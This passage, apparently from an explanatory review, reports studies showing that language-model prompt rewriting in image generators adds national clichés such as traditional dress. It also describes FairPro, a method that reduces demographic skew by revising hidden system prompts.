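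India was a partial exception. FLUX.2 drew bindis (forehead marks), dhotis (draped garments) and curry even from the original prompts, so some of the clichés came from the image generator. Rewriting added other clichés, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

Markedness scores for the descriptions also rose, but are harder to interpret. With FLUX.2, the typical increase was largest for the United States (0.084) and smallest for India (0.033), even though the American rewrites contained few strong cultural clichés, so some of the increase probably reflects extra detail of any kind. The flattening scores in this experiment run as high as 1.29, but an average of two shares cannot exceed 1. The researchers probably added prevalence and spread without dividing by two. That would not affect the percentage increases, which were largest for Britain, at 51.5% with FLUX.2 and 33.7% with Stable Diffusion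 XL.

The experiment covered only four English-speaking places, and none was among the most flattened. All the rewrites came from GPT-Image, for which the researchers had chosen a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, partly to save money. A larger model might write fewer clichés.

The researchers also ran one test outside the four English-speaking places, with prompts about Switzerland. They compared English prompts ending in "in Switzerland" with prompts in German, French or Italian, and with GPT-Image's rewrites of the English prompts. Changing only the language introduced terms such as "billboard" and "stovetop", whereas rewriting introduced "lederhosen" and "fondue". This suggests that the effect of rewriting isn't limited to the English-speaking places, but it hasn't been shown for Finland or Egypt.

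In the commercial systems, 33% to 46% of the words that distinguished a country's pictures also distinguished its rewritten prompts. The rest must have come from elsewhere, such as the generators' training data or less prominent words in the rewrites.

### Traditional dress for 206 nationalities

Alsudais covered far more countries with fewer prompts, using 2,060 pictures from DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Alsudais labelled the clothes by eye and counted clothing associated with the wider region as traditional, even if it came from a neighbouring country.

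Traditional clothing appeared in 28.4% of the pictures, slightly more often with DALL·E 3 (31.1%) than with Gemini (25.7%). The rate was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. In 15.9% of the pictures of jogging and soccer, someone wore clothes impractical for the activity, such as robes or a suit.

Only DALL·E 3's programming interface returned the rewritten prompts, so Alsudais could count the word "traditional" only in those. When a user asked for a Saudi couple cooking at home, the rewrite added "traditional Saudi Arabian attire" and a traditional dish.

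| Activity | DALL·E 3 rewrites with "traditional" | Pictures with traditional clothing, both generators |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking at home | 88.5% | 44.7% |
| Drinking coffee in a coffee shop | 31.5% | 42.5% |
| Jogging | 10.1% | 19.4% |
| Playing soccer | 4.3% | 23.3% |
| Working from home on a laptop | 1.0% | 12.1% |

Across all five activities, "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts for pictures that showed traditional clothing, and in 16.6% of those for other pictures. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of the word. About two-thirds of the insertions were in cooking prompts, where "traditional" may often have described only the food. Cooking also had the most pictures with traditional clothing, so the combined figures mix the effect of the word with the effect of the activity. Comparing pictures within each activity would be fairer.

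The word also can't account for most of the traditional clothing in the soccer pictures. It appeared in only nine of the 206 rewrites, yet nearly a quarter of the pictures by the two generators showed such clothing on a player or spectator. Rewrites can request it in other ways, though. One asked for people "dressed appropriately for the sport, while also reflecting their cultural context", and the resulting clothes were traditional and impractical. Unlike the WORLDVIEW researchers, Alsudais did not compare pictures made with and without rewriting, so the study shows a link but does not establish that rewriting caused the clothing.

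Developers who rely on common automated scores could miss the problem. When CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN, and GPT-4.1 mini scored how well pictures matched the prompt, all three gave higher average scores to those with traditional clothing. GPT-4.1 mini gave them an average of 80.0, compared with 74.4 for the others. When Alsudais removed the country from the text, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini scored the pictures without traditional clothing higher. A company that used such scores to choose its rewriting instructions could therefore pick ones that produce more clichés.

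### Instructions that depend on the request

Some recent open generators have a built-in language model that interprets each prompt under hidden instructions, known as a system prompt. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four such generators with four that have no built-in language model. Each generator made ten pictures for each of 1,024 prompts, most of them about people in various jobs. The generators with a language model followed prompts more closely but showed a stronger skew in gender, age, ethnicity and appearance.

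The two groups differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the instructions were responsible. Park and colleagues therefore removed the system prompts and examined how the language models represented neutral prompts such as "A botanist". The representations became less associated with either gender, and converting them back into text produced fewer gendered words.

Removing the instructions might make a generator worse at following requests, so Park and colleagues replaced them using a method called FairPro. The built-in language model lists the stereotypes each prompt might trigger, then writes new instructions that keep whatever the user specified and vary the rest. For "a female data engineer", the person must remain a woman, but her age and ethnicity can change.

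FairPro reduced the skew for prompts at every level of detail. It barely changed the generator Qwen-Image's score on a standard test of following instructions (from 0.877 to 0.874). It increased computation by 5% for Qwen-Image and by 23% for another generator, SANA1.5.

FairPro considers each request separately, so it could in principle avoid both the koala behind the politician and the mistake with the German soldiers. The published bias score can't show whether it avoids the mistake with the soldiers, because the score measures distance from an even mix of groups. An even mix is a reasonable target for images of botanists, but a racially varied German army of 1943 would also count as an improvement by this measure.
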